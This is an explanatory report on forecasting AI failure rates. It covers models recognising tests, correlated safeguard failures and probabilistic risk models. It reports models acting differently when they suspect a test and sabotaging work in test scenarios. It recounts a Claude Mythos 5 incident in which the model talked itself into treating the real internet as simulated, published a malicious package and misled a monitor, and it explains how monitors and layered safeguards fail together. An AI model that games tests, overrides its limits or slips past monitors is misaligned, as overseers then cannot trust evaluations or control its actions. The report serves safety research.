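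Williams and colleagues studied transcripts that GPT-5.2 produced in traditional tests, real conversations and simulated deployments, the three conditions that matter for a forecast. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test for misaligned behaviour, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

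| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations on all three measures.

The near-perfect detection of traditional tests was due as much to how obvious the tests were as to the detector's ability. In its reasoning, the detector cited cues such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly ones in which people asked for help with school assignments or informally tried out the model. The detector also had advantages over the model that wrote the answers, because it saw the whole transcript and was asked whether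 it came from a test.

The experiment was a best case for simulated deployments because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had helped to write. A new model might notice that the earlier answers were not its own. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring. When that model continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it said it was being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 in real use.

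GPT-5.2's rate in real use, measured with the same grader, was 10.3 per 100,000. The drop to 2.2 could mean that the newer model suspects tests less often or that it mentions its suspicions less often, and the count doesn't show which.

Stated awareness of being tested can also grow during training. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed an open model, Olmo3-32B, through its training. The share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness rose from 0.9 percent before the model learned to act as an assistant to 6.1 percent at the end. A test that one version of a model mistakes for real use may therefore not work on the next version.

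### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct experiments alter a model's internal activity to make it more or less aware of tests, a technique called steering. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, some of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that this happened only in some cases, in scenarios designed to tempt the model.

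*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering several open models changed how often they complied with harmful requests, and that the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. A developer therefore cannot assume that its tests make a model look safer than it is.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identifies a weakness in steering experiments, which is that the pattern of activity researchers add or remove may partly represent refusal as well as awareness of being tested. Removing it would then make the model refuse less even if awareness had no influence on its behaviour. The study also found individual neurons involved in both, which suggests that the two are connected inside the model but makes them harder to separate by experiment.

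Other studies compare answers that mention a test with answers that don't. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused more often when they mentioned a test, whether they described it as a test of safety or of ability. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, researchers at the company Goodfire and UK AISI concluded that stated awareness inflates measured safety. A correlation alone would not establish this, because a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and invites a refusal. Mentions of a test and refusals would therefore occur together even if neither caused the other.

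Researchers can get around this problem by editing the model's reasoning and leaving the request unchanged. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by inserting or removing passages in which it recognised a test. This is better evidence of cause and effect, although a model may not respond to an inserted sentence as it would to its own suspicion.

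Other evidence suggests that many models do not act on such cues. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it appears to be under observation. Only five models had a gap above 1 percent. In the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output expressed suspicion of a test in 12 of 20 runs. The model secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Sabotage was thus no less frequent in the runs with suspicion, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

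A model can behave differently in tests even when its visible reasoning doesn't mention them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in use. They resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The difference in behaviour persisted, at 7.0 percent in one model and 65.3 percent in another. Because both models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how often such a difference arises without that training.

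Evaluators already have to qualify their conclusions because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that awareness of testing had affected their behaviour. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. None of these studies gives developers a factor for correcting a measured failure rate.

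### A model that took the real internet for a simulation

Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. During the hacking exercise in which it published a malicious software package, it kept stating that it was in a simulation while it was acting on the real internet. The exercise had begun in a simulated environment. At one point it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI, the public repository where it was trying to publish the package, "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

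Anthropic at first largely accepted these statements. It now considers that a mistake, because the model's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let it continue. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79 percent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in about 1 percent of its steps.

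Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though the transcript by then contained more evidence that the internet was real. The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time when answering ordinary follow-up questions and 27 percent of the time when it was told the reply was a private note.

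To test whether the stated belief drove the behaviour, Anthropic edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. One version added details, such as genuine security certificates, that made it clearer the systems were real. Just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent with this change. Yet it still acted outside the permitted environment in about 45 percent of replays, much as before. Adding signs of a simulation made it express fewer doubts but did not significantly change its actions either.

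Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never used that route, but in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

A developer who measured only what Mythos 5 said about its situation would therefore have learned little about what it would do. Another possible explanation for the result is that the model simply continued what it was already doing, since each replay began partway through a long task. Analyses of the model's internal activity did not settle the question. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its environment simulated, one tool found a sign that the model represented the environment as real, but that tool can produce false explanations.

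Two other Claude models responded to different cues. An internal research model had spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real. When replayed from the point where it had originally stopped its attack, it backed off only 5.5 percent of the time. It always backed off when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when the statement was that the situation was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company, so further evidence made no difference. Its behaviour depended instead on whether it appeared to have permission. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the target from about 69 to 23 percent, and an explicit instruction cut it to zero.

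These results make simulated tests harder to interpret. In Anthropic's later simulation of the exercise, whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. In 76 percent of those runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it accepted the systems as real but took the people for bots or actors. The harmful actions matter even though the exercise was in fact a simulation, because a model can reach the same conclusion on the real internet. If it did so in 1 of 100 real tasks of this kind and then acted harmfully half the time, it would cause harm in 1 of 200.

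Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the error. Many training tasks are simulated, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

### More realistic tests

If models recognise tests by obvious cues, developers can remove the cues. Replaying real conversations does this well for ordinary chat. Dangerous situations are harder to replicate because developers have few recordings of them and have to invent the rest. Anthropic's automated tester, for instance, writes the human messages in its scenarios, and the model being tested may notice that another model wrote them.

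It is also unclear which details of a test make models aware of it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked. In the same experiments, removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) varied the type of research in its scenarios and the reason for it, and found no clear trend in how often a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing.

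Tests can underestimate a model's failure rate even if the model rarely recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises only 5 percent of simulated conversations as tests, but these include nearly all the conversations in which it would otherwise fail. The measured failure rate will then be close to zero. This overlap is plausible because a request for help with a cyberattack looks more like a test than a question about a recipe does.

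### Measuring awareness inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model recognizes a test without saying so. One method uses a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activity, in this case for whether a prompt looks like a test. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an evaluator. They then tested the probes on real conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

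However, the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model's answer would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for a probe pointing in a random direction. The models may recognise many tests without saying so, or the probe may respond to something else that separates benchmark questions from everyday chat, such as their style. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

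Steering is a more useful check for a forecast because it measures behaviour. A developer can suppress the model's apparent signal that it is being tested, run the test again and see whether failures increase. An increase is a warning, though it could also occur because the signal overlaps with refusal, so suppressing one weakens the other. If failures don't increase, the result is only weakly reassuring, since the developer may have suppressed the wrong signal. Strong steering can also damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues steered models to change how often they mentioned tests, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers.

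### Pilot use under observation

A developer can avoid much of the problem by releasing the model to its own staff or a small group of customers and watching how it behaves, including how it fails, on real tasks. Anthropic's monitoring after the fact now covers nearly all of its internal use of agents.

A fairly small pilot can reveal a large gap between test results and real use. In the example above, the forecast from the tests was 5 failures per 10,000 conversations, but the true rate was 100. If the forecast were right, a pilot of 3,000 conversations would produce 1 or 2 failures. At the true rate, it would produce about 30. The developer would then know that the forecast was wrong, but not whether the cause was the model recognizing the tests, because the pilot users might also have asked for different things.

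A pilot is much less informative about rare failures. By the rule of three, 3,000 conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A pilot is also a poor way to look for failures that would do serious damage the first time they happened.

Observers also have to recognise failures when they see them. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results.

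## When several safeguards fail together

The monitor that misjudged the Mythos 5 transcript made the same mistake as the model it was checking. Developers use several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how often the safeguards fail together, which a developer cannot work out from their individual failure rates alone.

### The case for layers

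Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that developers don't need to fully understand alignment if they can catch misalignment and correct it. The approach relies on "many largely-independent lines of defense". A developer audits a model at several points in training, for example by examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause and retrains the model from an earlier version. Monitoring after release gives further chances to catch problems.

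The essay concedes that no single method is reliable enough, but predicts that about half a dozen good ones would detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early system of roughly human ability. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its internal activity or written reasoning, tell real opportunities from tests, and get past people's spot checks.

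These obstacles add up only if getting past one doesn't help a model get past the others. A model that reliably recognised tests could pass every behavioural audit. The author acknowledges that correlated failures are possible, and that each round of retraining favours models that happen to pass the audits. With a full set of excellent audits, a developer might audit and retrain thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three, a few rounds could produce a misaligned model that passes them all.

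### What correlation does to the arithmetic

Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1 percent of dangerous inputs. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of the inputs, or 1 in 10,000. If each fails at rate p and their failures have correlation r, both fail at the rate p² + r·p(1−p), where r is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint rate to 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099, or about 11 in 10,000, which is roughly eleven times the rate for independent failures.

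The same correlation raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are better. If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, a correlation of r = 0.1 raises the rate at which both fail from 1 to 1.9 percent. If each fails 0.1 percent of the time, the same correlation raises that rate about a hundredfold.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example in which ten alignment techniques each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in 10 if their failures are perfectly correlated.

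The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts. If a monitor has a 30 percent chance of detecting each harmful attempt, the chance that it misses ten independent attempts is only 2.8 percent (0.7¹⁰). Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it claims that its monitoring would detect repeated harmful attempts. But if every miss has the same cause, such as a kind of harm the monitor can't detect, the chance of missing all ten is 70 percent, because a monitor that misses the first attempt will also miss the rest.

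The truth may lie between these extremes. Suppose the monitor cannot detect a fifth of the schemes a model might try and catches 37.5 percent of attempts at the rest, so its average catch rate is still 30 percent. If the model tries the same scheme ten times, all ten attempts go undetected about 21 percent of the time. After a hundred attempts the figure is still 20 percent, because the monitor misses a fifth of the schemes however often the model tries them.

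### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. For example, a single flood could disable both of a power station's backup pumps, even if each pump is very reliable on its own.

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate the probability of such events for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their methods to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used fault trees on a large scale. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities of those smaller failures would again assume that they are independent.

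The usual correction is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands and the beta factor is 0.1. Shared causes then stop both pumps once in 10,000 demands. Separate failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so they hardly matter. A third identical pump would add almost no protection, because the same causes would stop it too.

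Engineers can estimate the beta factor from long records of similar pumps and valves. AI developers have few comparable records, and they replace their models every few months. Jackson and colleagues add that the classical methods rely on engineers being able to list in advance the ways a system can fail, which makes them a poor fit for language models in open-ended use.

### Shared causes in AI systems

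*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to an AI auditor and the AI it audits. Every component they share, such as the model family, the alignment data or the host computer, could make both miss the same fault. Four shared causes are especially plausible:

- **The same base model.** A monitor built from the model it watches may find the same bad argument convincing.
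- **The same training data.** Companies train on much of the same public text, so their models may have the same gaps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that switching to a different vendor removes only part of the overlap.
- **The same blind spot in the threat list.** If nobody has thought of a kind of misuse, the refusal training and the filter will both leave it out, and so will the tests.
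- **The same configuration error.** One setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms turned off both the biological-weapons filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

Safeguards can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates a group of three AI reviewers in which two votes are enough to approve an action. When all three relied on the same corrupted evidence, they approved unsafe actions about 97 percent of the time, and giving them different model labels made almost no difference. Giving them separate sources of evidence cut the figure to 6.7 percent. The faults were programmed into the simulation, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often real reviewers fail.

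Safeguards can fail together even if they share no components, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and two unrelated safeguards each fail on 10 percent of hard cases and never on easy ones. Each then fails on 1 percent of all cases. If their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail on 1 in 10,000. Instead, both fail on 1 percent of hard cases, which is 1 in 1,000 overall, or ten times as often.

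### Do alignment techniques share failure conditions?

Dung and Mai drew on the literature and their own reasoning to judge which of seven conditions would defeat each of seven alignment techniques. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, and the possibility that checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

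Three of the techniques can be added to current training methods with few extra resources: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the two that use AI supervisors are also vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to the training process the three techniques share.

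Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns of internal activity associated with traits such as honesty. In the comparison, the two share only one failure condition, which is that a model generalises dangerously from its alignment training. Six of the seven techniques fail under that condition. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

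The comparison is useful as a list of what to investigate, but it can't supply a correlation for the formula above because it gives no probabilities, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some of the entries are debatable. Their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which make up most of Anthropic's proposed bumpers.

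### How often language models make the same errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13 percent. On the second, they did so 60 percent of the time, where random choice would give 33 percent.

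Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A developer that buys its monitor from another company may therefore get less variety in errors than it expects.

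*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance. The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' actual accuracy. A grader that resembles the model it grades may therefore underestimate that model's failure rate.

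*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong, but some of this agreement was due to flaws in the test.

Adding more AI judges helps less than their number suggests when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Those ten are equivalent, by a standard formula, to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families are equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

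These studies mostly concern exam questions or the grading of text. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to a real safeguard because it tests systems that check an agent's actions before they run. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a production database. If their misses were independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2 percent did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Pairs of judges from different companies did little or no better than pairs from the same company.

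The 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, missed 13.4 percent. Both the rules and one of the judges missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their failures were independent. No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the test, and someone who searched for actions that both would miss could make joint failure far more common.

### Measuring correlation before release

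A developer can measure how often two safeguards fail together by testing the second on inputs that the first has missed. Suppose the first misses 100 of 10,000 dangerous inputs. If the second also has a 1 percent failure rate and fails independently of the first, it should miss about 1 of those 100. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, it should miss about 11, which is easy to distinguish from 1. With a correlation of 0.01, it should miss about 2, which the developer could not reliably distinguish from 1 even though the joint failure rate would have doubled.

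Detecting a strong correlation is therefore much easier than establishing independence. Yang tried to show that the association between the rules and each of the four judges was within a narrow range around zero, but could not do so for any of them. All five safeguards missed the same action in only two of 560 cases, which is compatible with a true joint failure rate anywhere from about 0.04 to 1.3 percent.

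Measuring how often each pair of safeguards fails together still isn't enough to determine how often three or more do. Suppose three filters each miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and every pair misses 20 of the same requests. All three may miss the same 20, which is a joint failure rate of 2 percent. Or each pair may overlap on a different 20, in which case no request gets past all three. The pairwise correlations are identical in both cases.

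In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. Joint failure also depended on the form of the test. At least one model was right on each of 79 science questions when they were multiple choice, but all of them failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers. A developer would therefore need to measure joint failures directly, on the kind of task the safeguards will face.

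Even then, the correlation may differ in real use. Failures of the rules and judges in Yang's study were only about halfway between independent and perfectly coupled on a collection of risky code written by another team.

### Deliberate diversity and fault injection

Developers can make safeguards' failures less correlated by choosing safeguards that work in different ways. For each group of three of the four AI judges, Yang counted how many more dangerous actions would be stopped by adding either the fixed rules or the remaining judge. Across the four groups, the rules stopped 86 actions that the judges had let through, while the remaining judge stopped 22. These figures count a referral to a human as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the totals are 31 and 21.

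A safeguard's own failure rate poorly predicted how much it added to the other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but stopped none of the dangerous actions that the groups of judges had missed. Combining different kinds of safeguards doesn't make up for weak ones either. The original rules missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions on a set of tasks they weren't designed for.

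*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a well-chosen set of diverse safeguards can in theory do better than independent ones. Suppose one safeguard fails on 2 percent of requests in English and never in other languages, while another does the reverse. If half of all requests are in English, each fails on 1 percent of requests overall, but they never fail together.

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see which safeguards still work. A developer could switch off a filter and check whether monitoring notices, or feed false evidence to one reviewer and see whether the others approve the action. A developer could also test every route to a model with harmless requests that the filters should block, which could have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Anthropic's essay proposes a more demanding exercise, in which researchers who know all the bumpers train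 a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. If they succeed, the bumpers need work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Fault injection can show how many safeguards a given fault disables, but not how often that fault will occur. If a fault disables every safeguard in 3 of 10 trials and occurs in 1 of 1,000 deployments, it will cause a complete failure in about 3 of 10,000 deployments. The trials provide only the 3-in-10 figure, so the developer has to estimate the 1-in-1,000 figure from other evidence.

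## Risk models built from step-by-step probabilities

The damage a developer should expect from an AI model depends on how often all its safeguards fail together, but also on how many dangerous requests arrive, what people do with the answers, and how much harm each successful misuse causes. A risk model breaks a harmful outcome into steps like these, with a probability or frequency for each step and a size for the harm. Engineers call the general approach probabilistic risk assessment. It might estimate, for example, a 10 percent chance that a new AI model will add more than $1 billion to cybercrime losses in a year. A developer or regulator can then compare that estimate with a limit.

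The safety policies of the leading AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. For example, a model that writes good malware adds little risk if the criminals who want it already have something just as good, but a lot if it lets thousands of new criminals start launching attacks.

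### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works back from an accident to its causes and joins them with gates. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur for the accident to happen, while any one is enough at an OR gate. Suppose a dangerous answer reaches a user if the model's refusal and the output filter both fail, or if the request goes to an internal copy of the model that has neither safeguard. If the refusal fails on 2 percent of dangerous requests and the filter misses 5 percent of the resulting answers, the AND gate gives 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. If another 2 in 1,000 dangerous requests go to the unprotected copy, the OR gate brings the total to about 3 in 1,000.

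An event tree starts with an event and works forward, branching wherever more than one outcome is possible. If 10 percent of users who receive a dangerous answer act on it, and the target's defences stop 80 percent of them, then 2 percent of these answers lead to harm. Joining the two trees gives about 6 harmful outcomes per 100,000 dangerous requests. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how severe the harm is, which could range from a stolen password to a regional power cut.

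According to Jackson and colleagues, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to combine event trees and fault trees on a large scale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the study, set up a review group that endorsed the method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The commission accepted this criticism in 1979. AI risk models are even more prone to this error because most of their numbers come from people's judgement.

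### The six-step method

Murray and colleagues adapt these techniques to AI and have tested them mainly on cyberattacks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example. They keep a small set that is plausible, common in the past or especially likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that an expert can estimate.
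3. Estimate every parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past cases and statistics.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do. In practice these are benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a range for the yearly harm.

There are three kinds of parameters: how often someone starts the sequence, the probability of each step, and the harm if the whole sequence succeeds. For deliberate misuse, the researchers split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI could increase the number of attackers by drawing in people who previously lacked the skill, or the number of attempts by speeding up existing attackers' work.

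Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If half of all attackers get into a network and 40 percent of those who get in can steal data, 20 percent succeed overall. This is correct even if skilled attackers do better at both steps, because the 40 percent refers only to those who got in. In that case, an expert who instead estimated the share of all attackers able to steal data from an open network would make the result too low.

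Adding steps doesn't always improve a risk model. Narrow questions are easier to match to a benchmark and can reveal which step holds attackers back. But an expert asked whether a state-backed group could break into a network can consider any way in, while a detailed model includes only the ways its builders thought of. Two experts may also picture different methods when they estimate the details, and combining their answers could describe an attack that neither had in mind.

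### A worked example

Suppose many small firms use an AI agent to pay their bills, and criminals send them fake invoices. The agent should reject these, and an employee reviews every payment it proposes. The table gives invented estimates, with ranges meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

| Parameter | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices sent per year | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
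| Chance that the agent accepts one | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that the employee then approves it | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Average loss per paid invoice | $1,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The best guesses give 20 paid invoices a year and a loss of $100,000. The loss would be $1,000 if every parameter took its low value and $10 million if every parameter took its high value. The span between these extremes is too wide for a 90 percent range, because four independent errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

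A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing a random value for each parameter, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and each range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the results will be between about $8,000 and $1.2 million. The top of that range is about 140 times the bottom, although no single parameter has a range wider than a factor of 25. The average result is about $310,000, three times the product of the best guesses, because a few very large losses raise the average.

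A developer could then ask which parameter most needs further study. In this example, the upper limit is 12 times the central estimate. Knowing the agent's failure rate exactly would only reduce that multiple to about 11, while knowing the number of fake invoices exactly would reduce it to about 7. Better safety tests can therefore leave the risk estimate almost as uncertain as before if most of the uncertainty is about what criminals do. Murray and colleagues likewise expect that research on quantities such as the number of attempts may at first be more useful than research on probabilities, which can never exceed 1.

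The simulation also depends on the errors being independent. If one unknown, such as the skill of the criminals, pushed all four parameters up or down together, the range would return to $1,000 to $10 million. Similarly, if a model hid its abilities during testing, every estimate that relied on its benchmark scores would be too low, across many scenarios.

Even a correct range for the average loss doesn't show the chance of a rare disaster, such as a single $50 million fraud, because the experts estimate only the average loss per invoice, not how much losses vary around it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and recommend modelling those events separately.

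### Bayesian networks and broad bands

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the things that directly affect its probability. It can represent a shared cause that a simple chain of steps leaves out. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the unskilled half complete each step 10 percent of the time. Each step succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 25 percent chance of completing both. The true figure is 41 percent (half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1²). The network can also be used to update probabilities when new evidence arrives. If investigators learn that an attacker has completed the first step, the chance that he is skilled rises from 50 to 90 percent, and his chance of completing the second step rises from 50 to 82 percent.

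The extra detail requires more probabilities, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes can need a separate one for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defences that adapt to each other.

Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, but fill it with small fault and event trees and leave out many of the possible connections. For example, they do not model the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack as its chance of success rises. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, emphasize the connections more. Their network is meant to show whether a threat, such as AI-assisted phishing, has crossed a level of risk that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

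A third approach uses broad bands instead of precise probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) places each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, which together give one of ten risk levels. The probability of a harmful scenario is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor puts these at 50 percent, 1 percent and 10 percent, the product is 1 in 2,000. If each band covered a factor of ten, the assessor would record only that the probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

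Bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but they discard information. A developer could cut a risk from 9 to 2 in 10,000 without changing its band, while a rise from 9 to 11 in 10,000 would move it up a band. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can also create false precision, particularly when a company uses them to compare very different kinds of harm.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who increasingly agreed that the field needs several risk models rather than one. Participants doubted that more complex models are worth building when the data are so poor. Increasing a model's parameters from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Most current models assume no such correlations, which is hard to defend because an AI system that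 is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too.

The choice of method depends on the decision it will inform. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold even though both predict that training employees would prevent more damage than a better filter. That shared prediction is enough to decide where to spend money, but not to decide whether the risk is below a legal limit.

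### Turning test scores and judgements into probabilities

To connect benchmark scores to the probability that a crime will succeed, Murray and colleagues rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to such a model could write a certain type of malware.

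Suppose the experts answer 20 percent for an easy task, 30 percent for a medium one and 50 percent for a hard one. A new model that solves everything up to a point halfway between the medium and hard tasks would get about 40 percent. The developer can therefore update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again. But all models that solve every task would get the same value, however much more they could do.

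The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert answers alone, discusses the answers with the group, and then revises privately, after which the organisers combine the revised answers. For every question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. In the final simulation, each run takes all its parameters from one randomly chosen expert, so it never combines one expert's estimate of attackers' skill with another's estimate of their number. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field of attack, and few people do.

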